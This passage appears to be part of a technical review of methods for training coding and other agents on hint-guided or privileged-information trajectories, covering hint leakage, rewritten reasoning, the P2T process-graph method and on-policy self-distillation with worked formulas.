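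Their main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores and must first find the objects it needs. The hidden information includes where the objects are. When a student looks for a phone by opening one drawer after another, a teacher that knows the phone is on the desk advises that phones are often on desks. With GPT-4o as the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter student improved from solving 65.7% of unfamiliar games to 91.8%. GPT-4o itself solved 65.7% without the hidden information. On a set of command-line tasks, where the hidden information was the correct command, a 70-billion-parameter student improved from 60.3% to 71.8%.

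Choudhury and Sodhi then varied how openly the teacher used the object locations. After one round of corrections, the student solved 73.1% of the games when the teacher ignored the locations and 91.0% when it used them discreetly. When the teacher used them openly, the student solved only 5.2% of the games, far fewer than before it had received any corrections.

In one example, the task is to put two kettles in a cabinet, and the kettles are on stove burners 3 and 4. The open teacher tells the student to go straight to burner 4 because the kettle is there. The discreet teacher also sends the student to burner 4, but explains that kettles are usually found on stove burners or countertops. The student could have thought of this reason itself, and it will help in other kitchens. But it doesn't explain why the student should try burner 4 before burner 1, so a little of the hidden information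 still gets through. This does little harm in this game, since a wrong guess wastes only a move or two.

They also prove a bound that describes the trade-off. Let $J(\pi)$ be the student's total reward over $T$ steps and $J(\pi^E)$ the teacher's. After $N$ rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}J(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{T}J(\pi^E)\;-\;H(\pi^E)\,\big(\epsilon(\pi^E,T)+\gamma(N)\big).$$

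Here $\epsilon$ is the realizability gap, the distance between the teacher's choices and those of the best policy that sees only the student's history. $H$ measures how much harm a single wrong action can do, and $\gamma$ is the average error left over from the training rounds. Giving the teacher more hidden information improves its performance but widens the realizability gap.

The best teacher under this analysis stays close to what it would have done without the hidden information. If $s$ is the hidden state and $h$ the visible history, it chooses an action (together with the reason for it) with probability

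$$\pi(a \mid s,h)\;\propto\;\pi^E(a \mid s)\,\cdot\,\pi^E(a \mid h)^{\lambda},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ holds it more tightly to the visible history. A step scores well only if the informed teacher favours it and a blinded teacher would also have found it plausible. Choudhury and Sodhi could not compute this for GPT-4o, which did not give them the necessary probabilities, so they approximated it with the instruction to keep the secret.

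Telling the teacher not to reveal anything was not enough when it demonstrated whole games itself. Choudhury and Sodhi trained a student on such demonstrations, and it solved 42.5% of games, while LEAP's student had solved 65.7% before it received any corrections. When the student trained on demonstrations succeeded, it was quick, averaging 8.4 actions against 12.7, but it could not recover from mistakes because it had never seen any. This matters for coding agents because the hint methods below mostly train on complete successful attempts.

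### Hints about patches, files and signatures

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought hints to software tasks. The agent first tries to fix an issue unaided. If it fails, another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads the issue, the reference patch and the error trace, then writes a hint that gives a plan, explains what the failed attempt got wrong, and names the files and usually the functions or lines to change. The agent then starts again with the hint in view and a prompt to explain its thinking "as if you did not have access to the hint".

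The hint is therefore concealed while the agent writes, and nobody edits the attempt afterwards. For training, Da and colleagues pair each successful guided attempt with a failed unguided attempt at the same issue. They then use direct preference optimization, which makes the student more likely to write the successful attempt than the failed one. Their algorithm stores each pair with the issue text but without the hint.

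The hints helped only modestly, even though they named the file. The average number of successful attempts across the 817 training tasks rose from 138 to 165, or from 16.9% to 20.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the 72-billion-parameter student resolved 9.4% of issues before training, 19.8% after training without the guided attempts, and 22.4% after training with them. Given 32 attempts per issue, the model trained without the guided attempts solved 34.2% of issues at least once, and the model trained with them solved 38.4%.

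Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave the opposite result. A student fine-tuned on successful attempts scored 20.8% without guided attempts in the training set and 16.8% with them. The reported margins are about ±3.5 points on scores of this size, so both the earlier 2.6-point gain and this 4.0-point loss could be noise. Da and colleagues think the fine-tuned student overfitted to the guidance prompt. That explanation fits best if the hint was still in the training text. If they had removed it, we would expect the same loss from the imitation gap. Preference training may also have a weaker effect than supervised fine-tuning, whether good or bad. In LEAP, the same kind of corrections raised the student from 65.7% to 91.0% through supervised fine-tuning but only to about 71% through preference optimization.

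In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) put much more work into removing the traces. They built 11,133 tasks in 11 programming languages and selected some that strong models had consistently failed. A program extracted the signatures of important functions (their names and arguments) and a map of dependencies between parts of the code from the reference patch. The researchers added these to the agent's system prompt. With these hints and several attempts per task, the success rate on such tasks rose from about 0% to about 70%.

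A filter first discards any attempt that does not end with a submission or whose actions or tool outputs contain words related to the hint. If such words appear only in the agent's reasoning, a language model that hasn't seen the hint rewrites that reasoning but keeps the path to the solution. Another model scores the result on whether the agent reproduced the bug, proposed a plausible fix, checked it and followed good engineering practice. Human reviewers look for attempts that rely too heavily on the hint, and can cut steps, have the reasoning rewritten or reject the attempt.

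The keyword filter can't search for everything a hint reveals. If the hint gave the signature of a new function that the hidden tests call, every successful patch must contain that function, and filtering on its name would discard all the successes. The filter can only look for vaguer signs, such as mentions of a hint. In the rewriting step, the rewriter has to supply a reason for an action that the agent took because of the hint, which amounts to rationalization one step at a time.

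Wang, Ramalho and colleagues tested the data on SWE-bench Multilingual. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 5,016 synthetic attempts resolved 5 of the 300 issues. Adding 145 hint-guided attempts, each from a different issue, raised this to 11, and a larger mix with 800 additional attempts raised it to 20. A 32-billion-parameter student went from 12 to 25, although its largest mix also contained twice as many synthetic attempts. The additional data were useful, but these results don't establish that the cleaning worked. The synthetic attempts were all in Python and the benchmark contains no Python, so the real tasks may have helped by adding other languages. The researchers did not compare these results with training on uncleaned attempts, or on unaided attempts at easier tasks in the same languages.

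The same pipeline has a simpler remedy when the tests require a detail that nobody could guess, such as a function name that the issue doesn't mention. It adds the function's signature to the issue text. Every agent that attempts the task then sees the name, so it is no longer privileged information, and an agent that uses it has a visible reason to do so.

### A short hint at the start

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, tried to limit the damage by revealing less in the hint. Their method, HHD, also starts from a failed attempt. DeepSeek-V3 reads the issue, the reference patch and a compressed record of the failure, then writes a hint of two or three sentences that clarifies the issue without mentioning the patch. HHD adds the hint to the end of the issue text before a new attempt begins, and the agent gets no further help. Successful attempts, both hinted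 and unhinted, become training data for the next round.

Training ran for three rounds on SWE-Gym tasks, and the final test used the best checkpoint from each method. Scores are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved on the first attempt.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-72B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 43.0 | 35.2 |
| Successful unaided attempts only | 44.0 | 38.0 |
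| Plan supplied by an informed expert | 45.6 | 38.6 |
| Informed expert picks each action | 45.8 | 39.4 |
| HHD hint inserted partway through | 47.2 | 41.0 |
| HHD hint at the start | 51.2 | 42.0 |

The row with the expert's plan adapts Agent-RLVR to supervised fine-tuning, so it is not a direct test of the original. DeepSeek-V3 was weaker at these tasks than the model it advised, so the student is unlikely to have merely learned a stronger model's skills. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the larger model scored 21.0% when trained with HHD and 18.3% when trained on unaided successes. A baseline that prompted the agent to reconsider at a critical step also reached 21.0%.

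Wang, Li and colleagues argue that HHD works because the agent writes the whole attempt itself, which keeps the training data close to its natural behavior. They attribute the weaker result of the mid-attempt hint partly to a mismatch between the agent's behavior before and after the hint, and partly to the lack of help early on. But an attempt written with a hint in the prompt is natural only for a model that can see the hint. They say they fine-tune on successful attempts, but not whether the hint stays in the issue text. Removing it may leave the student with no visible reason for what it learns to do, while keeping it provides that reason but trains the student on clearer issues than it will face.

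One of their examples shows how serious this can be. A user of pandas, a Python library for data tables, asked for a new argument called `suffixes` on a function that compares two tables. The hint names the argument `result_names` instead and gives its type and default values. The hint is short and far from a complete solution, but nothing in the issue would lead an agent to that name. Without the hint, the record shows a user asking for one name and an agent choosing another, and a student trained on it learns to disregard what the user asked for.

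### Counting references to the hidden material

*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can hide what it has read, using a different task in which a model reads summaries of related papers and proposes a research idea. The hidden material, called an anchor, comes from a paper that scientists later published. It explains how that paper built on the earlier work and lists criteria that a good proposal should meet. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model write proposals with the anchor in view, then planned to train the same model on those proposals with the anchor removed.

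They compared six ways to stop the model from giving the anchor away, plus a baseline without precautions. Each produced 50 outputs, five for each of ten problems. They counted an output as a leak if it directly referred to or quoted the anchor, and checked for this by keyword search and by reading all 50 outputs. A language model judged how many of the anchor's criteria the proposals met.

| How the model received the anchor | Outputs marked as leaks | Criteria met |
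|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 50 of 50 | 83.6% |
| Presented as the model's own expertise | 0 of 50 | 100% |
| Compressed to single keywords | 0 of 50 | 52.2% |
| Restated as qualities of a good proposal | 2 of 50 | 100% |
| Used to revise an unaided draft | 2 of 50 | 100% |
| Worked in through stages of reflection | 2 of 50 | 95.5% |
| Reduced to weights for the criteria | 1 of 50 | 70.1% |

The four leaks recorded for the revised drafts and the staged reflection were false positives, because the model had used "criterion" in an ordinary academic sense. Chen and colleagues conclude that careful prompting reliably prevents copying, but the samples are small. Even zero leaks in 50 independent outputs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, and five outputs for the same problem are not fully independent.

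The test counts references to the hidden material but doesn't measure its influence, which the last column suggests was strong. When Chen and colleagues presented the anchor as the model's own expertise, references to it fell from 100% to zero, but the proposals met more of its criteria than before. Without an anchor, the same model met about 11% of the criteria on the paper's main benchmark. That benchmark used other problems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the anchor shaped the proposals. Compressing the anchor to keywords, which did withhold information, cut the share of criteria met to about half.

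This may do little harm for research ideas, since a good idea can follow from the papers even if the writer had help finding it. Training on the concealed proposals raised the share of criteria the unaided model met from 10.9% to 16.3%. For a coding agent, a leak count of zero would rule out copied answer text but not conclusions that the agent's reasoning doesn't support.

### What the hint leaves behind

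The main objection to all these methods, which SWE-Trail's test already raised, is that deleting a hint does not delete the decisions it caused. *SPROUT* (2026) reports this problem from experience with coding agents. It restarts an agent from a saved point in an earlier attempt and must give it a correction based on test feedback. When the correction came as a user message, the agent often recited it, quoted test names or expected values from it, or cited it to justify later actions. Removing the message from the training record left the turns that responded to it "without a visible cause".

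Rewording those turns doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a hint for the moto bug mentions the helper `_filters_from_querystring`, and the agent's first action is to search the repository for that name. A rewriter can remove every mention of the hint and add a sensible guess that the project probably has a helper for reading filters, but that guess doesn't explain how the agent knew the exact name. The steps after the search may be well supported, since the agent reads real results, but the choice of search term is still unsupported, and choosing it is the step the student most needed to learn.

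*SPROUT* replaces the message with an action. A model given the feedback writes the agent's next turn, which must read as a natural continuation of the attempt and may not mention hidden tests or other branches. A judge filters out turns that break these rules. The turn stays in the training record, so the record shows what led to the later steps, but the method relies on the judge to remove turns that nothing earlier in the record explains.

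Defenders of hints can reply that a hint often only shortens the search. Suppose the moto hint says only that the fault lies in how the function reads its filter. The agent still has to get from the suspicious line to the helper by itself, and a student could have taken each of those steps on the evidence visible at the time. The hint spares the agent some dead ends, and deleting it leaves a derivation that an unaided agent might have produced with luck. HHD's gain on SWE-bench Verified is easiest to explain if many of its attempts are like this.

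The reply holds for some hints and some attempts, but we can't tell which from passing tests. It fails completely for the pandas argument `result_names`, because there is no derivation of that name for the student to learn. Even a fully supported attempt lacks the dead ends, and their absence hurt the performance of the student that learned from LEAP's informed demonstrations.

In principle, a trainer can correct for the hint with arithmetic instead of deletion. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* describes a method called Guide, which adds hints only to problems where all of the model's attempts have failed. It then adjusts the weight of the hinted attempts so that training improves the model for prompts without the hint. The standard weight for this purpose is

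$$w \;=\; \frac{\pi(\tau \mid x)}{\pi(\tau \mid x, \text{hint})},$$

the probability of the attempt without the hint divided by its probability with it.

In the four-file example, a blinded teacher searches first 80% of the time and goes straight to the correct file 5% of the time. If a hint changes these figures to 10% and 90%, the searches get a weight of 8 and the direct edits a weight of about 0.06. After weighting, searches make up 94% of the successful attempts, the same share as under outcome filtering.

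The correction weakens the training signal from hinted solutions to hard tasks. If the unaided model would take the decisive step once in a thousand attempts and the hinted model always takes it, the weight is 0.001, and the example the trainer wanted has almost no effect. Practical algorithms soften such extreme weights, which restores some of the hint's influence. Guide improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks by up to 4% for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

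## Turning the patch into a graph of facts to discover

A hint stays in view for the whole attempt, so any step may depend on it. *From Patches to Trajectories* describes Patches-to-Trajectories (P2T), a method that tries to confine the answer's influence to a few steps, which another model can inspect one at a time. In the reverse phase, language models study the reference patch and list the facts a developer would have had to discover before writing it. In the forward phase, a blinded agent attempts the task. If it is missing one of these facts, another model may rewrite one of its steps to point it toward that fact, and the agent then continues, still blinded.

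As in *SPROUT*, the rewritten step stays in the training record. Only that step still needs a justification, and P2T is designed to make it follow from what the agent has already seen.

### Working backwards from the patch

The reverse phase produces a process graph. Each node contains a statement, a type, and an "unlocker", which consists of an action that would reveal the statement and the output of that action. In the moto graph, one node contains the statement that the neighbouring function `describe_security_groups` reads its filters with the helper `_filters_from_querystring`. This is a static fact, meaning that anyone can read it in the code. Viewing the lines around that function reveals it.

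Dynamic facts can be discovered only by running code. For moto, one such fact is the form the keys take in a real request. The graph also contains milestones, which the agent must produce: a script that reproduces the bug, an analysis of the cause, a plan, the edit itself, and a check that the edit works. As in an ordinary coding agent, the permitted actions are viewing a file or the issue, running a shell command, creating or editing a file, and writing down a thought. Every action must be complete enough to copy and run.

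Two models, a proposer and a critic, take turns building the graph. The proposer reads the issue, the repository, the patch and the tests, then works backwards from the patch. It lists every distinct change, traces the code between each change and the symptom the user reported, and searches the repository for places that already do the same thing correctly. It must run each action and record the real output, because an output paraphrased from the patch could include details the unfixed code would never show. The critic then keeps, removes or revises each proposed node and tells the proposer what to investigate next.

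The graph has to meet three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the nodes leave no logical gap between the issue and the patch.
- **Non-leakage:** a developer without the patch could think of each action from the issue, the repository and the preceding nodes.
- **Feasible ordering:** no action depends on something that the agent could only learn later.

Sufficiency and non-leakage can conflict. When a hidden test requires wording that can't be inferred from the issue or the code, the graph must either leave a gap or contain an unsupported node. If the critic works, P2T should usually get no training data from such a task, which seems right.

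### What the critic rejects

The critic prunes any node that fails one of six hard checks, two of which deal directly with leakage. A statement fails if it describes what the patch does, since it should describe the code before the fix. An action fails if it refers to the patch, the test changes or "hidden hints", which are probably the comments that developers left under the original issue. The dataset page *SWE Gym* lists these comments in a separate field. They can reveal where the fix goes. In another moto task, a maintainer's comment links to the line of the source file where the patch begins.

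The other four checks are about whether a node is sound:

- Running the action again on the unfixed repository must give the recorded output.
- Milestones must come in order, so a plan needs an earlier analysis and an edit needs an earlier plan.
- A fact may make only one claim.
- Edits must match the existing source exactly and must together reproduce the reference patch.

Less serious faults lead to a revision, in which the critic might merge duplicate facts or narrow a file view from 500 lines to the 10 that matter.

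In the first round on the moto bug, the proposer suggested five nodes. Four described the unfixed code: where the faulty lookup was, how the neighbouring function read its filters, what keys a real request contained, and how the backend skipped filtering when it received no filter. The fifth ($c_2$ in the paper) gave the fix, which was to call `_filters_from_querystring()` at line 197. The critic pruned this node as "the patch itself" and told the proposer to break it down into the location of the bug, the correct pattern elsewhere in the repository, and a plan that combined the two.

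The content of $c_2$ therefore returns later in the graph as the plan. In P2T, whether a statement leaks depends on when it appears as well as on its content. This one would be a leak as an opening fact, because nothing yet supports it, but it is legitimate as a plan because the agent has seen the evidence by then.

The second round added five more facts, including how the helper works and that the other request handlers also use it. The finished moto graph had 10 facts and 6 milestones. In general, the loop stops when a round leaves the set of nodes unchanged, when the proposer has nothing to add twice in a row, or after six rounds. It settled by the third round on 96% of tasks.

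An ordinary program then orders the nodes. It makes one node a prerequisite of another if the later node's action mentions a file, name, line or value that first appeared in the earlier node's output. It also orders milestones from reproduction to validation. If an action mentions a name that no earlier node reveals, the program adds no prerequisite for it, and the node looks available from the start. The critic has to catch these cases.

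Across 1,815 SWE-Gym tasks, the graphs had a median of 18 nodes. About two thirds of the nodes were static facts, 17% were dynamic facts, and the rest were reproduction scripts, analyses and plans. An agent can therefore learn most of what the patch presupposes by opening a file or running a search.

*SWE-Ladder* (2026) divides up the answer without a language model, using fixed rules to split each verified repair into the changed files and lines, the tests that the repair should make pass, and the patch. It uses these parts in another kind of training, in which a teacher scores the student's own output and receives only the part that matches the current stage of training. Fixed rules remove the need for a proposer and a critic, but a list of changed lines doesn't explain how anyone could have found them. For the moto bug, the list would include line 197 but not the comparison that shows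 what is wrong there.

### Redirecting one step

The forward phase builds a trajectory a few steps at a time. From the current point, the blinded agent writes two possible ten-step continuations, which the paper calls seeds. Each runs in its own copy of the sandbox, so an edit in one can't affect the other.

The curator may then change one step in each seed. It picks a position and a fact that the agent is ready to discover, and writes a replacement step that moves toward that fact. P2T returns the sandbox to that position and runs the replacement, and the blinded agent writes the rest of the ten steps afresh. The result is at most four candidates: the two untouched seeds, and a version of each with one rewritten step. (The paper's pseudocode tries a replacement at every position and for every available fact, but the settings for its experiments allow only one per seed.)

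The curator is instructed to write what a skilled developer might naturally think next. It must reason only from what the agent has already seen, and name only files and functions that have already appeared. If the action that reveals a fact involves a name the agent hasn't seen, the curator must first choose a smaller action that reveals the name. It may not mention a patch, a graph or any kind of guidance.

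Restricting the curator to one step per candidate makes its effect easier to judge. A rewritten candidate matches its seed up to the rewritten step, and the agent itself continues from there. The comparison is imperfect because the agent samples its steps at random, so its continuation might have differed even without the rewrite.

*PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hidden list of facts to guide agents that search the web, but it intervenes less. When the agent retrieves a page containing a fact on the list, the system highlights the passage. The agent still chooses every action, and the highlights add no text to the page. *PrimeSeeker* removes the highlights before training, so the student may see the agent pick one sentence out of a long page with no sign of what drew attention to it, although a verifier discards trajectories whose steps lack visible support.

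### Measuring progress

P2T compares candidates by counting how many nodes of the graph each one establishes. A node is established only if the agent has taken an action equivalent to the node's action and the output entails the node's statement. Viewing a wider range of lines than the node specifies is fine. Seeing a function's name is not enough if the statement concerns what the function does.

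Let $U_{t-1}$ be the set of nodes established before step $t$. The frontier $A_{t-1}$ consists of the nodes outside $U_{t-1}$ whose prerequisites are all inside it, so these are the discoveries the agent is ready to make. If $N_t$ is the set of nodes that step $t$ newly establishes, its progress is

$$\mathrm{Prog}_t = \frac{|N_t|}{\max(|A_{t-1}|,\,1)}\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[N_t \subseteq A_{t-1}\big].$$

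A step that establishes one of four available facts scores 0.25. The last factor sets the score to zero if the step establishes a fact before that fact's prerequisites. An agent that produces a plan without an analysis therefore gets no credit for the plan.

The premature step scores zero but stays in the candidate segment, so P2T can still select the whole segment if the other nine steps score well enough.

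The score for a candidate segment $s$ adds up the progress of its steps and multiplies the total by a check on the curator's work:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(s) = \mathrm{Ground}(s)\cdot\sum_{t\in s}\mathrm{Prog}_t .$$

If $y'$ is the rewritten step and $h$ is everything before it, the check is

$$\mathrm{Ground}(s) = \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Ents}(y')\subseteq \mathrm{Obs}(h)\big]\cdot \mathrm{Claim}(y',h).$$

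Both factors are either 0 or 1, so if a rewritten step fails either test, its candidate scores zero, however much progress the candidate makes.

To compute the factor with $\mathrm{Ents}$, a program extracts the file paths, function names, line numbers, error types and similar items from the rewritten step and checks that each has appeared before. The paper's main text counts only items from earlier observations, but its appendix also counts items from the agent's own earlier messages. Under the appendix's version, a function name that the agent had only guessed would count as known.

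$\mathrm{Claim}$ is the verdict of a language model judge that reads the issue, the attempt so far and the rewritten step. Every assertion in the step must already appear in the issue or the attempt so far, or be one short inference away from them. The judge must reject a step if the agent names a root cause before its symptom has appeared, or states what a function "probably" does without having read it. The step must also continue naturally from the attempt so far, without a sudden change of focus.

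Untouched seeds pass this check automatically because the agent wrote them without privileged information, which is a good reason to trust that they don't leak. But an agent without that information can still state a cause before reading the code. The judge never examines such a step, and the student may learn to imitate it.

### Choosing a segment and moving on

P2T doesn't simply take the candidate with the most progress. It sets a minimum score $\eta$ and picks the shortest candidate that reaches it:

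$$s^\star = \arg\min_{s}\ \mathrm{Len}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Eff}(s)\ge\eta .$$

P2T measures length in steps or tokens. If no candidate reaches the minimum, it takes the one with the highest score. Preferring short segments is meant to remove detours and repeated reading. With GLM-5 as teacher, the finished trajectories averaged 57 steps, compared with about 66 for the same model's unaided successes on the same tasks.

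P2T adds only the first five steps of the winning segment to the trajectory. It discards the other five and generates new candidates from there, so that an early choice doesn't commit it to a poor continuation. A rewritten step in the second half of a segment can therefore help the segment win but never reach the training data, though the curator can try again in the next round.

If a rewritten step fails the check, the curator cannot try the same change again in that round. Otherwise it could keep rephrasing a claim that depends on hidden knowledge until the judge accepted a version.

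The paper offers a proof that choosing the shortest acceptable segment each time produces the shortest acceptable trajectory among those built from the candidates the procedure generates. The proof treats successive segments as separate, although in practice P2T replans halfway through each one. The paper also acknowledges that a slightly longer segment now could allow a much shorter route later. The proof is therefore best read as a justification for a sensible rule of thumb.

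When the agent declares that it has finished, P2T runs the hidden tests and discards the trajectory if the patch fails, so the method still ends with outcome filtering.

### Ten steps of the moto attempt

The paper describes one round of the moto attempt in detail. The agent has reproduced the bug and found the faulty line. Four facts are now on the frontier: the neighbouring function uses the helper, the old lookup needs an exact key, the backend passes filtering to another function, and the existing test masks the bug.

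One seed goes on to cover the backend, which moto calls the model layer, and the other covers the tests. The curator makes one change to each to direct the agent to the neighbouring function.

| Candidate | Facts newly established | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend seed, untouched | Backend passes on the filtering | 0.25 | 4,700 |
| Test seed, untouched | Existing test masks the bug; lookup needs an exact key | 0.58 | 8,700 |
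| Test seed, one step rewritten | Neighbour uses the helper; backend passes on the filtering; backend skips it when no filter arrives | 0.70 | 5,400 |
| Backend seed, one step rewritten | Neighbour uses the helper; what the helper does; other handlers use it too | 0.70 | 4,300 |

P2T chooses the rewritten backend seed, which is the shortest of the four and ties for the highest score. Its score of 0.70 is the sum of three steps. Finding the neighbour's use of the helper establishes one of four available facts and adds 0.25. It also makes two more facts available, which brings the frontier to five, so the next fact adds only 0.20. The last fact is one of four available and adds 0.25.

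In the untouched test seed, the first fact opens up nothing new, so the next is one of only three and earns 0.33. It would earn less if the first fact had opened up further discoveries. This side effect of the scoring is small, but it runs against the purpose of the score.

The example also departs from the stated rules in two places, which would matter to anyone rebuilding the method. In the untouched backend seed, a single file view shows both that the backend passes on the filtering and that it skips filtering when it receives no filter. The second fact depends on the first, so it is not yet available. Under the formula, the whole step should score zero, but the example gives it 0.25 for the available fact and no credit for the other. That seems fairer, because an agent that opens the file can't avoid seeing both facts.

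The other discrepancy is in the minimum score. The experimental settings define it as half the number of facts on the frontier, which would be 2 here, and no candidate could score that high. The example uses about 0.5, which makes sense for a score built from fractions. The paper also says that both untouched seeds fall below this minimum, although it gives the test seed 0.58. Neither inconsistency changes which candidate is chosen in this round, because the winner is the shortest and no other candidate scores higher.

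### The step that the curator wrote

In the original backend seed, the agent produced an empty thought before it opened the backend file. The curator replaced the empty thought with a short message proposing to first check how `describe_security_groups` reads its filters, because "it's the closest sibling and should reveal the standard pattern". The accompanying action searches the request-handling file for that function and the word "filters".

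The step passed both parts of the check. The paper reports that every name in the step had already appeared. The judge accepted the comparison because the agent had opened a file where the end of the neighbouring function was visible just above the faulty one.

According to the paper, the judge would have rejected a replacement that blamed the bug on exact key matching, the ungrounded leap described earlier. That fact was also on the frontier, but the agent hadn't yet seen how `_get_param` works. An acceptable step toward it would be to read the function.

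In this example, P2T kept four steps from the winning segment, one fewer than in its usual settings. The curator wrote only one of the messages in those steps. The attempt then continued from there to the one-line fix.

Without the redirection, the same agent decided the backend was at fault. It spent about 100 more steps adding a group ID to the class that represents a rule and changing the response template, and broke `test_create_and_describe_security_grp_rule`. Moto's developers had rewritten that test in the commit that fixed the bug, *EC2: describe_security_group_rules now uses Filter-argument*. The new version filters by security group and requires exactly one rule to come back.

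Some hidden knowledge still shapes the successful attempt. Comparing the neighbouring function and opening the backend file were both reasonable steps, but the curator chose the comparison because the graph showed that something useful was there. LEAP's discreet teacher did much the same when it sent the student to the right burner with a general remark about where people keep kettles. Here the student learns to check how similar code nearby handles the same problem, which is a good habit on other bugs too. It would learn less from a redirection that looked just as natural but helped only in this repository.

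### Who sees what

P2T tries to prevent leaks largely by controlling what the model in each role can read. The same underlying model fills most of these roles, with a separate prompt for each, so keeping the roles separate depends on what those prompts contain.

| Component | Reference patch | Hidden tests | Process graph | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Yes | Yes | All nodes so far | Issue, repository, critic's feedback |
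| Critic | Yes in the appendix, no in the pseudocode | Yes in the appendix, no in the pseudocode | All nodes so far | Issue, repository |
| Curator | No | No | Target node, frontier and established nodes | Issue, attempt so far, step to replace |
| Claim judge | No | No | None | Issue, attempt so far, rewritten step |
| Establishment verifier | No | No | One node at a time | Issue, attempt so far |
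| Blinded solver | No | No | None | Issue, attempt so far, repository through its tools |

The paper is inconsistent about what the critic receives. In the pseudocode, the critic receives only the issue, the repository and the nodes. The appendix on the prompts adds the patch and the tests, but the prompt itself lists only the patch of those two. The critic probably does receive the patch, because it has to confirm that the edits in the graph reproduce the patch.

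Because the critic sees the patch, it can easily recognise a node that repeats the fix. But it also has to decide whether someone without the patch would have thought of an action, and knowing the solution may make the path to it seem more obvious than it was. A critic without the patch would be better placed to judge this, but less able to spot a copied answer.

The curator's entry under "reference patch" also needs a qualification. The curator's prompt omits the patch, but the graph comes from the patch, and the plan near the end of the graph describes the fix in words. A curator that targets the plan therefore sees the answer. An edit node reveals more, since its action contains the new code. The curator may never receive edit nodes, because the paper's counts of nodes "in scope" exclude them, but the pseudocode lets it target any node on the frontier. The agent should have established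 the facts that support the plan before the curator targets it, so P2T relies on the order of the graph and the check on the rewritten step to keep the curator from using the answer too early.

The limit on leakage from outcome filtering doesn't cover every step here. Choosing among four candidates can reveal at most two bits about the answer. A 60-step trajectory built five steps at a time involves 12 such choices, which reveal at most 24 bits, plus a little more from the final test. But the curator may write up to 12 of those 60 steps after reading nodes derived from the patch. Counting choices doesn't limit what those steps can reveal, so P2T relies on the name comparison and the claim judge to catch leaks in them.

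## Letting an informed copy of the model grade the student's own words

In on-policy self-distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes the training text, which is what "on-policy" means. Unlike in P2T, the informed model may see everything but writes none of that text. The student attempts the task from its own context, and then a copy of the same model reads the attempt with the answer also in view. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the copy assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's.

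A good argument for this arrangement is that the informed model adds nothing to the trajectory, so there are no hints to delete or rewritten steps to justify. If the hidden tests contain a function name that the issue never mentions, the teacher can't put that name into the student's attempt and can only make it more likely in later attempts.

This method also helps the student correct its own mistakes, which LEAP's informed demonstrations couldn't do. When the student has opened the wrong file, a copy that has been given the right one can favour turning back, so the student learns to turn back in the situation where it will need to.

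Outcome filtering yields no training data from tasks that the teacher never solves, but an informed copy can score failed attempts too, so the student can still learn from them. Because teacher and student are the same model, they assign similar probabilities to most tokens, such as those that complete a file path or close a bracket. Training mainly changes the student's predictions where access to the answer makes a difference.

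### The loss

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed a version for mathematics that they call OPSD. The student sees only the problem $x$ and writes an attempt $\hat{y}$. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, a reference solution $y^\star$ and an instruction to solve the problem with its own approach after understanding the solution. The student's attempt follows, as if it were the teacher's answer. The loss is

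$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(p_{T,n}\,\big\|\,p_{S,n}\big)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in $\hat{y}$, and the average runs over problems and the student's attempts at them. At position $n$, $p_{S,n}$ is the student's distribution over the next token, given $x$ and the part of $\hat{y}$ written so far. The teacher's distribution $p_{T,n}$ is conditioned on the same text, with only the solution $y^\star$ and the accompanying instruction added. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are.

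The teacher's probabilities are a fixed target, so each update changes only the student. Zhao and colleagues also froze the teacher's weights at the starting model, which made training more stable. Robert and Qader give the example of a 1,024-token attempt and a vocabulary of about 150,000, for which each model produces a table of probabilities with 1,024 rows and about 150,000 columns. The teacher can fill in its whole table in one pass because the student has already written the attempt.

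### One token in detail

Suppose that at some point in its reasoning, the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.30 and "so" a probability of 0.70. The teacher has extra information showing that the reasoning is on track, so it gives them 0.05 and 0.95.

Zhao and colleagues mainly measure the gap with the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over the teacher's choices:

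$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.30}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.70}=-0.090+0.290\approx 0.20\text{ nats}.$$

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The reverse KL divergence averages over the student's choices instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.05}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.95}=0.538-0.214\approx 0.32\text{ nats}.$$

The model computes its probabilities from one raw score per token, called a logit. Under forward KL, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p_S-p_T$. This is $+0.25$ for "wait" and $-0.25$ for "so", so the update lowers the logit for "wait" and raises the one for "so". One step of size 1 on the logits would reduce the probability of "wait" from 0.30 to about 0.21. Reverse KL also lowers the logit for "wait", with a slope of 0.44. With either loss, the student learns to hesitate less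 at this point, even though the teacher's confidence came from a solution the student will not have.

The two divergences differ more when the teacher gives high probability to a token that the student gives almost none. In the moto bug, suppose the helper function's name is a single token, with a probability of 0.001 under the student and 0.90 under a teacher that is given the patch. Forward KL raises the token's logit with a slope of 0.90, but reverse KL does so with a slope of only 0.009, because it weights each token by the student's own probability. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover all the tokens the teacher might produce, while reverse KL mostly adjusts the probabilities of tokens the student was already likely to produce. This makes reverse KL slower to teach both an unexplained name and a useful new idea.

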